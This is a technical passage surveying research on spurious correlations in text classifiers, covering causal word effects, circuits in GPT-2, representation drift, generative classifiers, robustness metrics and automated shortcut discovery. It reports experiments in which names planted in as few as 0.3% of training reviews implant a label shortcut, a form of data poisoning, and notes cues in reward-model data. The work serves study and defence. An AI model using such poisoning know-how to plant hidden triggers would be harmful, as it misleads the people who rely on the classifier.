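Another way to sort words is to estimate how much each one changes the label and discard those with small effects. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) counts a word as causal if one would expect it, all else being equal, to help determine the label. "Boring" qualifies, but "free" does not, even though it appears often in negative book reviews.

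Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, show why a small effect is weak evidence that a word is spurious. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", removing "excellent" leaves a sentence that is still positive, so the word appears to have little effect. They measured the average treatment effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) and Y(0) are the labels with and without the word, and a positive review is labeled 1. In reviews of Kindle books, the effect of positive words averaged 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, and 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. A fixed threshold on the effect could therefore discard a word because of the other words in the sentence.

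Cheng and colleagues instead use the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS). They calculate these from observed data by assuming monotonicity, meaning that a word never pushes some texts towards a label and others away from it. Suppose, for example, that "excellent" raises the chance of a positive label from 50% to 90% in a neutral sentence, and from 90% to 98% in one that already contains "marvelous".

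| Rest of the sentence | Average effect | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.40 | 44% | 80% |
| Contains "marvelous" | 0.08 | 8% | 80% |

Necessity (PN) falls with the average effect, because "marvelous" can make a sentence positive without "excellent". Sufficiency (PS) stays the same, since "excellent" would still turn four in five of the remaining non-positive sentences positive. The advantage therefore comes from PS, and a method that gave PN most of the weight would have the same weakness as the average effect.

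The improvement in practice is modest. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compared the methods' choices with words that people had labelled as spurious. In two sets of reviews, 39% to 46% of the words chosen using PN and PS were on the human list, compared with 32% to 45% for average effects. On one set of toxic comments, the simplest version using PN and PS did worse, at 29% against 42%. Monotonicity can also fail when a sentence contains "not", "never" or "hardly".

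A byline's measured effect can shrink in the same way. If the reporter's fabricated stories also quote people nobody can trace, the quotations may already be enough to identify a story as fabricated, and the byline will seem to add little. The byline would still help identify a fabricated story with no quotations.

### Deciding whether to remove a name

Whether to remove the byline depends first on the task. The byline is useful evidence for an editor choosing which stories to check, but a public service that relied on it to label individual stories as fabricated would mislabel the writer's 20 true stories.

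It also depends on what might change. Suppose a classifier that sees only the wording labels 70% of the reporter's stories correctly, now and in future. Labelling all her stories as fabricated is correct 80% of the time, but if she reforms and fabricates only 20% of her work, that falls to 20%. If p is the probability that she reforms, the byline gives the higher expected accuracy only when

0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p > 0.7

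which means p must be below one in six. The archive contains the same 80 fabricated and 20 true stories whether p is 1% or 50%. Her record by year might reveal a trend, but it could not tell a developer that the newspaper is about to start checking her sources.

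## How a classifier learns to rely on a name

To see how a classifier comes to rely on a name, researchers need data in which they control how strongly the name predicts the label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) built such a dataset, ActorCorr, from film reviews. Grunenwald and colleagues later used it to test training that penalises unstable features.

A tagging program first found the actors' names in each review and replaced them with slots where the researchers could insert the name of any actor of the same gender. They then cut each review to two sentences, around a name if the program had found one. In the training data, they inserted one "good" actor's name only into positive reviews and one "bad" actor's name only into negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily, in four pairs: Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, Meryl Streep and Kristen Stewart,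 Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, and Cate Blanchett and Megan Fox.

For each pair of actors, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 24,862 reviews, half of them positive. The prompt listed two possible answers for the sentiment, "A" for negative and "B" for positive, and the researchers compared only the logits of those two. They tested each model on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions: with its original actor, the good actor and the bad actor. When the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, the average accuracies over the four pairs were as follows.

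| | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Eshuijs and colleagues summarise the damage as the anti-correlated accuracy change (ACAC), the average drop in accuracy when a name that contradicts the label replaces the original one:

ACAC = ½ [(84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)] ≈ 33 points

When the planted name agrees with the label, accuracy rises instead, by about 13 points on positive reviews and 17 on negative ones.

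The 0.3% amounts to only 72 reviews. (The paper gives 0.03% in one place, but that would be about 7 reviews.) At 1%, the classifier followed the planted name in nearly every answer, and accuracy on negative reviews with the good actor fell to between 1% and 7%. At 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, the effect varied between pairs. Accuracy on negative reviews fell by about 15 points when the good actor was Freeman or Blanchett, but by less than one point when it was Streep or Hanks. Each pair had only one training run at each frequency, so the difference could come from the names themselves or from chance in training.

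A planted link between a name and a label can affect a classifier even when the link is imperfect. Eshuijs and colleagues varied a name's purity, the share of its appearances that carry its usual label. When names appeared in 0.1% of the reviews with a purity of 80%, accuracy on conflicting examples still dropped by 4 points. In the Weibo training data, Trump's link to "real" was purer than 80% and was based on a similar number of examples, though the task and language were different.

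### From the name to the label inside GPT-2

GPT-2 keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the text. Each of its twelve layers adds two things to that vector:

x^(l+1) = x^l + a^l + m^l

Here x^l is the vector that enters layer l, and a^l is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. m^l is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. GPT-2 computes the answer from the final token's vector after the last layer.

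Because that vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much any one component z contributes to the answer. They multiply its output by the difference between the vectors that produce the logits of "A" and "B":

LD(z) = z · (w_A − w_B)

A positive logit difference favours "A", the negative label. But a head can favour "A" for reasons that have nothing to do with the actor, so Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to isolate the influence of the name. It takes three runs of the model:

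1. The researchers run the model on a positive review that names the bad actor, and record the logit difference.
2. They run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens, and store the output of every component.
3. They repeat the first run, but replace one component's output with the stored version and let the replacement travel only along a chosen path, for example straight to the final answer.

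If the logit difference changes a lot in the third run, the component was carrying the name's influence along that path.

In 200 positive reviews, patching a few attention heads near the end of the network changed the answer most, especially one in the last layer. Eshuijs and colleagues call these Label Heads. No MLP had much direct effect on the answer. The researchers then patched again, letting each replacement affect the answer only through the Label Heads. In this test the MLPs did matter, and the one in the first layer mattered most.

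The name therefore seems to affect the answer in two steps. Early MLPs add features associated with "Nicolas Cage", for example, to the vectors of the tokens in his name. Near the end of the model, a Label Head attends strongly to those tokens and copies the features to the final token, which pushes the answer towards "negative". The main Label Head attended more strongly to the planted name than to random names, and its output favoured the label more strongly.

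Words that follow the name cannot change the features stored at its tokens, because GPT-2 passes information only forwards through the text. This is why Eshuijs and colleagues describe the heads as making premature decisions that bypass the context. "Vote" may be a better word than "decision", since the rest of the review still affects the output, and the classifier got 54% of the positive reviews right despite the bad actor's name. But after a vote in the last layer, only one MLP remains that could correct it.

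The researchers checked how much of the effect this circuit explains by running the classifier on reviews containing a random name and inserting the bad actor's stored signals only along the circuit.

| | Random name | Bad actor | Random name with the bad actor's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Negative reviews | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

The circuit reproduced about 57% of the drop on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones, so the rest must come from outside it. Repeating the search with other names and frequencies turned up different heads, nearly all in the last three layers, so a developer would have to repeat the search after each training run. The search also becomes harder as the planted names become rarer, because more components are then involved.

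### Tracing the words and switching off the heads

The circuit suggested a way to find shortcuts that nobody planted. Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) first selects the heads whose output shifts the logit difference by more than a set threshold. It then gives each token i the score

HTA(i) = Σ over selected heads of A(T, i) · LD(xᵢW)

where A(T, i) is the attention weight that the head gives token i from the final token T, and xᵢW is what the head would copy from that token. Suppose a head gives "Cage" a weight of 0.6 and the copied features would shift the logit difference by 3. "Cage" then scores 1.8. If "dull" has a weight of 0.1 and a shift of 4, it scores only 0.4, although it is the better evidence.

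Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with two established methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients, on 1,000 positive reviews, each in one version with the bad actor's name and one with a random name. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on many altered copies of a text. Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. HTA and LIME ranked the bad actor's name above the random one about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off, and it needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

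On reviews without planted names, HTA also picked out the rating "4/10", with the highest score on "10", the token that completes the rating. Such precise token scores can mislead, because a model may gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its closing full stop, and HTA would then report the full stop as the important token.

Switching off the Label Heads removed most of the shortcut. In the one model for which Eshuijs and colleagues report the result, ACAC fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. The repair was uneven. Accuracy on negative reviews with the good actor rose from 32% to 62%, still 11 points below accuracy on the same reviews with their original actors. The researchers also warn that other heads can compensate for the ones switched off. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) has since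 applied the head-level approach to models that read chest X-rays.

### How the representation of a name drifts

Training can also change how the model represents the name itself. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this in RoBERTa in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They gave the model one word at a time and averaged the vectors from its last layer. They listed each word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning on a labelled dataset. A word's nearest neighbours are the vocabulary words whose vectors point in the direction most similar to its own.

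One experiment used only Amazon reviews that contained "book" and had a positive label, or contained "movie" and had a negative one. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted", while "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable".

The same happened to names in unaltered data. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had already given "Spielberg" as an example of a word that goes with positive reviews without expressing a positive opinion. In SST-2, the film-review dataset that Chew and colleagues used, the link holds 92% of the time. Fine-tuning changed the neighbours of "Spielberg" from other surnames, such as "Rosenberg" and "Goldberg", to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". In a set of toxic and harmless comments,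 "Canada" moved from near "Spain" and "Italy" to near "ridiculous" and "stupid". Once the vector for "Spielberg" resembles the one for "exquisite", the classifier's last step has little basis for distinguishing the two words.

To put a number on the drift, Chew and colleagues define a word's spurious score as

(1/K) Σᵢ |f*(nᵢ) − f*(nᵢ′)|

where nᵢ and nᵢ′ are the word's i-th nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, K is 100, and f* is the prediction of a reference classifier trained on unbiased data. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which had no planted link, scored 0.03 either way, so the drift did not spread to a near-synonym.

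The score can also help find spurious words. Nobody has an unbiased reference classifier for real data, so Chew and colleagues had to use the fine-tuned model itself. In each of three datasets, human judges considered five or six of the ten highest-scoring words to have no causal relation to the label. One of these words was "not", so masking every word on the list would remove information the classifier needs.

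As a remedy, Chew and colleagues keep the model close to its pretrained state. The simplest version freezes the language model and trains only the classification step on top. Another adds a penalty for every parameter θⱼ that moves away from its pretrained value θⱼ⁰, with a weight λ:

loss + λ Σⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

The table compares these with standard training and with a model trained on unbiased data. In the toxic comments, the planted cue was the word "people". The "link broken" columns give accuracy on unfiltered examples that contain at least one of the planted words.

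| Training | Amazon, link intact | Amazon, link broken | Comments, link intact | Comments, link broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen language model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on parameter changes | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Standard, on unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The penalty recovers most of the lost accuracy without requiring anyone to identify the spurious words, and it lowers accuracy by less than two points when the link is intact. However, these results are for common words perfectly linked to labels. Because the penalty preserves the pretrained model, it also preserves the model's existing associations with a word, which matter more for a famous politician's name than for "book". Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot remove bias from pretraining.

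Drift is probably only part of the explanation. Chew and colleagues retrained only the classification step of the biased Amazon model on unbiased data, and its accuracy when the planted word no longer predicted the label rose from 53.3% to 88.9%. The drifted vectors must still have contained most of the information needed to tell a planted word from an opinion.

### Whether the training objective matters

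All the classifiers so far learn P(y | x), the probability of the label given the text, and are therefore called discriminative. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), how probable the text is given each label, and then picks the label with the highest P(x | y)P(y). For text, developers put a token for the label in front of each training example and train a language model to predict the words that follow. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each label token and compare the probabilities it gives to the words:

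log P(x | y) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative training protects against shortcuts. When a detector is trained to predict labels with cross-entropy loss, the gradient for an example's logit is the predicted probability minus the label. Suppose the name alone lets the detector give an aligned story, one whose name points to the correct label, a 99% chance of that label. The gradient's size is then only 0.01, so the story hardly affects the model, whatever evidence its other words contain. The model then fits the few conflicting stories by memorising them. A generative model has to predict every word, so it can always keep learning from the aligned stories.

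Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments, an archive of comments on news articles, by measuring how strongly each example affected the model's parameters during training. The effect of majority examples soon vanished in the discriminative model, but in the generative model the effect stayed about the same for majority and minority examples throughout training.

A generative classifier still uses the name even though it also learns the other words. In the invented data about the senator and the mayor, 10 of 100 fake stories and 90 of 100 real ones name the senator. His name therefore adds log(0.10/0.90) ≈ −2.2 to the logit for "fake", as in the discriminative detector. The hope is that the other words add enough to outweigh it.

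A simulation by Li and colleagues indicates when generative classifiers will avoid relying on a shortcut. Each example has a core feature drawn from a normal distribution centred on the label, +1 or −1, with standard deviation σ. It also has a spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time, and further features that are pure noise. The generative method, linear discriminant analysis, weights each feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. If the spurious feature is +1 or −1, its weight with ample data is 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4. With σ = 0.15, the weight of the core feature is 2/0.15² ≈ 89, so the spurious feature has little effect. With σ = 0.6, the core weight falls to 5.6, and the classifier mislabels about 37% of the examples whose spurious feature contradicts the label, compared with 5% if it used the core feature alone. In the simulations,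 the generative method did better than logistic regression on these examples at σ = 0.15 and worse at σ = 0.6. A generative classifier should therefore rely little on a name when the wording is a more consistent guide to the label, which is hard to guarantee for fake news.

Li and colleagues' generative classifiers had the best accuracy under distribution shift on all five real-data benchmarks, four of which are image datasets. On the fifth, CivilComments, the generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy than standard training (61.4% vs. 53.3%) but lower average accuracy (79.8% vs. 90.6%).

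Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, report the opposite for text. They object that linear discriminant analysis has an advantage on the simulated data because it assumes normal distributions and has an exact solution, whereas logistic regression is fitted step by step. They first repeated the simulation with two small neural networks of nearly equal size (17,410 parameters for the discriminative one and 18,440 for the generative one). The discriminative network did better both overall and in the worst group. But the generative network's accuracy fell to near-random as they added noise features, which looks more like a failure to model the data than reliance on a shortcut.

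Kasa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English. On test reviews with randomly assigned styles, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative GPT-2. They also report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure can't come from the same test, because GPT-2 would misclassify nearly all the reviews in one group, which makes up a quarter of the test set. It does fit a test set that keeps the training set's link between style and sentiment, where judging by style alone would score 90%. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture and pretraining, so Kasa and colleagues do not treat this comparison as proof that the training objective caused the difference.

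The two papers disagree most directly on CivilComments. Both use language models trained from scratch, with the label token either before or after the text. Putting the label first makes the classifier generative, while a model with the label last still learns to predict the words but classifies in a single run, as a discriminative model does. Kasa and colleagues call this second version pseudo-generative.

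| Model | Label before text: average / worst group | Label after text: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.8% / 61.4% | 91.7% / 35.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, 30 million parameters | 89.7% / 27.1% | 91.6% / 52.9% |
| Kasa and colleagues, 120 million parameters | 90.0% / 36.7% | 92.1% / 54.0% |

The average accuracies may explain the conflict. Only about 11% of the test comments are toxic, so labelling every comment "non-toxic" gives an average accuracy of about 89% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model has these scores. A model that never answers "toxic" is not using the mention of a demographic group, although Kasa and colleagues interpret the zero as a complete failure on the hardest group.

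Li and colleagues' classifier must have made the opposite error, since its average is well below that of always answering "non-toxic". As they describe it, the text version compares P(x | y) without including P(y), so it treats toxic and harmless comments as equally common. When 11% of comments are toxic, this moves every logit about 2 towards "toxic", enough to turn a 20% chance of being toxic into 66%. That raises accuracy on toxic comments and lowers it on harmless ones, whether or not the classifier relies on identity mentions. Li and colleagues also chose their final model by accuracy averaged equally over the two labels, while Kasa and colleagues used a weighted F1 score, in which the harmless comments dominate.

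A discriminative classifier that Li and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments reached 58.1% accuracy in the worst group and 90.1% on average. The generative advantage shrinks to about 3 points against this baseline. But they also report that across many training runs, generative classifiers did better in the worst group than discriminative ones with the same average accuracy. A cleaner test would compare the groups after adjusting the thresholds so that both kinds of classifier flag the same share of comments as toxic.

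## How the drop on shifted data is measured and its cause found

Suppose that a share q of the examples in a test set are aligned, so the name points to the correct label, and the rest are conflicting. If a classifier labels a fraction a of the aligned examples correctly and a fraction c of the conflicting ones, then

accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·c

With invented values of a = 0.95 and c = 0.60, accuracy is 91.5% when q is 0.9, 77.5% when q is 0.5 and 63.5% when q is 0.1, although the classifier is the same each time. When the aligned share goes from q₁ to q₂, accuracy drops by

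(q₁ − q₂)(a − c)

This kind of drop therefore occurs only when the name's link to the label changes and the classifier does worse on conflicting examples. Among the Weibo items naming Trump, the share of real ones fell from 97% to 33%, which would lower the accuracy of a detector with the values above from 94% to 72% on those items. If only one item in 50 named him, overall accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point, so it can hide a large drop on one name.

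The formula assumes that a and c stay fixed, but new topics can lower both. Suppose each falls by 10 points while q falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Accuracy drops from 91.5% to 67.5%, and someone who blamed the name for all 24 points would put the gap between a and c at 60 points instead of 35. With a₁ and c₁ for the old data and a₂ and c₂ for the new, the drop is

(q₁ − q₂)(a₁ − c₁) + q₂(a₁ − a₂) + (1 − q₂)(c₁ − c₂)

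Here the changed link accounts for 14 points and the harder texts for 10.

A change in how common the labels are can also change c. Suppose c = 0.60 is the average of 80% on real stories about the mayor and 40% on fake ones about the senator, in equal numbers. If fake stories rise from half of all stories to three quarters, and fake and real stories each name the two politicians at the same rates as before, q stays the same but c falls to 0.50.

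### What each test can show

The table applies the formula to the classifier above and to two other invented ones.

| Classifier | a | c | 90% aligned | 50% aligned | 10% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the name | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| Relies on it less | 90% | 80% | 89% | 85% | 81% |
| Follows the opposite of the name rule | 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

**A split by date** trains the classifier on earlier texts and tests it on later ones. It is the most realistic test because it includes everything that changed, but it therefore doesn't show how much of the drop comes from names. It also covers only one period. Some names in the Weibo data became better predictors in 2018 and others became worse, so gains and losses can partly cancel out.

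A random split of the old data is a poor substitute for shifted test data. In the table, it would favour the classifier that relies more on the name, even though that classifier does better only while more than 80% of examples are aligned. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reviews earlier experiments and finds that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy on three natural language inference benchmarks with severe shifts. On question-answering data with milder shifts, the two rose together.

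**A test set with the correlation reversed** exposes reliance on a known cue, but a classifier can also score well on it by following the opposite of the cue, as in the last row of the table. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, using a benchmark of questions about images in which answers common in training are rare in the test. They built a guesser that ignores the image and favours whichever answers were rare in training for that type of question. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 43% for a standard model and 73% for the best published method in their comparison. On held-out questions from the training data, the guesser scored 55% and the standard model 79%.

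Many published methods had their settings chosen on the reversed test set, which can accidentally favor the same trick. Their developers then retrained the models on more balanced data, where the trick does little harm, before measuring ordinary accuracy. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both ordinary and reversed data. For a news detector, that means reporting a and c together.

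A hand-written test set can introduce its own difficulties. In natural language inference, models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share most of their words. HANS, a test set built to expose this, contains pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a large inference dataset, and tested it on pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. Its accuracy was 93.6% on such pairs from MNLI and 56.2% on those from HANS. For the smaller BERT-base, a paper by He reports 82.5% on MNLI and 12.9% on HANS. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar grammar, because HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives.

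**Worst-group accuracy**, unlike average accuracy, does not depend on how common each group is. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), BERT with standard training averaged 92.6% accuracy on CivilComments but scored 59.0% on its worst group. This figure does not show why the group does badly. The reason may be the threshold for labeling a comment "toxic", as in the dispute over generative classifiers.

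The measure also becomes noisy when groups are small. In the same experiments, the worst of the six groups in the MNLI test data was neutral pairs with a negation word, and it had only 87 examples. One more correct answer raises accuracy in that group by more than a point, and at 77% accuracy the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Taking the minimum also biases the result downward. If 16 separate groups of 100 examples all had a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured figure would typically be around 73%. The problem is worse for individual names. Only one of the nine Weibo items naming Samsung in 2018 was fake, so accuracy on fake items naming Samsung could only be 0% or 100%.

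**Swapping one name for another** directly tests the classifier's dependence on the name. When He replaces "Spielberg" with "Zhang" in a positive review, the sentiment stays the same, so any change in the prediction comes from the name. The test works on unlabelled texts, but measuring a change in accuracy, as ACAC does for planted actors' names, requires labels.

The result of a name swap depends on the replacement name and the rest of the text. In the earlier example of a story about the senator, a neutral name would raise the chance of "fake" from 33% to 82%, and the mayor's name would raise it to 98%. If the wording had added 5 to the logit instead of 1.5, the chance would be 94% with the senator and over 99% with the mayor. The label would stay the same, so counting changed labels would miss the effect. A swap also doesn't measure how much accuracy the classifier will lose next year,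 because that depends on how q changes. It tests only the name, so it misses reliance on a job title or home town left in the text.

### A benchmark of planted shortcuts

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, used reversed test sets to compare seven kinds of shortcut in three classes.

- **Occurrence:** the cue is the word "honestly", any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, or a mention of a country as opposed to a city.
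- **Style:** the cue is formal or casual language, or imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, rewrote the texts.
- **Concept:** the task is to predict a beer's rating for how it feels in the mouth. The cue is whether the review also discusses aroma or appearance, or how favourable its comments on aroma are.

They planted the occurrence and style cues in Yelp reviews and in Go Emotions, a dataset of short texts labelled with emotions. In Yelp's training data, for instance, "honestly" appeared in none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of the five-star reviews. The ordinary test set kept this pattern and the "anti-test" set reversed it. For countries and cities, they added an opening sentence that gave the place where the review was written. They used different places in training and testing, so a model had to learn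 the category, not just memorise names, to exploit the cue.

The table shows how many points of macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, the models lost on the reversed sets. The first five rows are for Go Emotions and the last two are for beer reviews.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Phrases like "honestly" | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
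| Country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Formal or casual | 49.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Aroma or appearance discussed | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The place names barely affected the Llama models, but style affected them almost as much as it affected BERT. Larger models were not consistently more robust. On Yelp reviews with "honestly", Llama 2 13B lost 56 points and Llama 2 7B only 4. But Zhou and colleagues do not mark the 56-point loss as statistically significant, so much of it may come from unstable training.

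They also tested three methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none resisted all seven kinds. One, A2R, bases its prediction on selected sentences. It lost less than half a point when the shortcut was place names in Yelp reviews, probably because each place name was in a separate sentence that A2R could leave out. It lost 32 points when the shortcut was formal or casual language, which affects every sentence, compared with 21.5 for BERT.

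These losses overstate what a typical shift would do. They compare a test set where the cue helps with one where it misleads, and at full strength the cue perfectly separates the lowest rating from the highest. The models are also old, and the newest is from 2024. Experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava, which also use old models, support the point that a stronger model is not safer everywhere. After standard training, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS and BERT 52.4%, but RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was lower, at 55.7% against 59.0%.

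### Finding cues that nobody planted

With real data, developers first have to find out which cues a classifier uses. Ravuru and Srivastava automate this search in the discovery stage of their system, UNMASK.

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives small batches drawn from 5,000 training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
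2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against examples. GPT-4o rewrites faulty code, and the system merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part, with a correction for the number of patterns tested.
4. The system ranks the survivors by strength of association, coverage (how many examples with the label contain the pattern) and precision (how often the label is right when the pattern is present). It keeps the top ten.

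On MNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to ten. The odds ratio measures the strength of association. For example, negation words appear in the hypotheses of 32% of contradictions and about 14% of other pairs, which gives odds of 0.46 and 0.16 and an odds ratio of 2.9.

An association in the data does not prove that a model uses the cue, so a verification stage follows. It first checks whether the classifier over-predicts the associated label on conflicting examples. All ten cues passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa, but conflicting examples can differ from others in more than the cue. GPT-4o therefore edits texts to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. The measured effect is

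Δp = average of [p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)]

where y is the label associated with the cue. A cue counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points and a significance test at the 1% level supports the fall.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Δp in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
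| Over 40% of distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
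| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Every" or "always" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last row is better read as inconclusive, although Ravuru and Srivastava take it as evidence that a strong association in the data need not affect the model. Its estimated effect is about the same as that of negation words, but it was tested on 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

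On CivilComments, six of UNMASK's ten cues were lists of identity terms, although the language model had seen no identity labels. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found only insults. Both classifiers used all ten cues. For BERT, removing religious terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing words such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. These figures are upper limits because the edits also removed other known cues. When the edits removed one cue and kept the rest, nine of the ten still passed for BERT. "Idiot" is a questionable entry on the list because toxicity here means rudeness, and an insult is direct evidence of it.

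Names are harder for this method to find because the prompt specifies patterns that recur in a batch of about 40 examples. A name that appears in 0.3% of texts, which was enough to mislead GPT-2 in the film-review experiment, would appear in only about one batch in nine, and almost never three times in the same batch. None of the ten cues UNMASK found in SST-2 was a name, although "Spielberg" is strongly linked to positive reviews there.

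### The null result on sentiment

The cues from SST-2 and from IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, were sentiment words. Five cues from SST-2 and eight from IMDB had enough examples to test on BERT, and none passed. Removing them changed the probability by an average of 0.3 points in SST-2 and 0.7 in IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success because words such as "excellent" do express sentiment, so the method should not flag them as shortcuts.

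BERT may still use these words. As with "excellent and marvelous", a word's measured effect is small when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion. Removing the only word that shows an opinion in a sentence would leave no opinion, so the system would reject the edit unless GPT-4o expressed the praise in another way. The test therefore measures whether BERT needs one particular wording of the praise. The result also comes from a single training run on each dataset.

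### Cues in reward-model data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery stage on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot responses. It tests reward models, whose scores are used to train chatbots. In the safety section, apologetic language was associated with preferred responses (odds ratio 25.5). In the section on staying focused, responses of more than 300 words tended to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In mathematics, offering to help solve the problem step by step was associated with preferred responses (odds ratio 22.7). In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates survived.

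They tested no reward models, so it is not known whether any model uses these cues, though one could. Some of the cues may not be spurious. The strongest association, with an odds ratio of 161, was between preferred responses and refusing a request that involves personal information, and refusing may be the right answer.

### Whether an edit changes more than the cue

The fall in probability measures the effect of the whole edit. In one published example, the premise says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies it because "no one knows" the style. GPT-4o changed the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown", and it also deleted "all" twice from the premise. The system recorded four cues as removed, including negation in the hypothesis, even though "cannot" is also a negation. The code missed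 it because its word list contains "can't" but not "cannot". An edit like this could understate the effect of negation, while the other changes could raise or lower the result.

An edit that changes the correct label is a more serious problem, because the old label should then become less probable. A graduate student checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 preserved the label, including 45 of the 50 inference edits. If the other 10% of inference edits each lowered the old label's probability by 80 points, they alone would lower the average by 8 points, as much as the measured effect of negation. Their true contribution is probably smaller, because all five were borderline cases, such as replacing "never" with "rarely".

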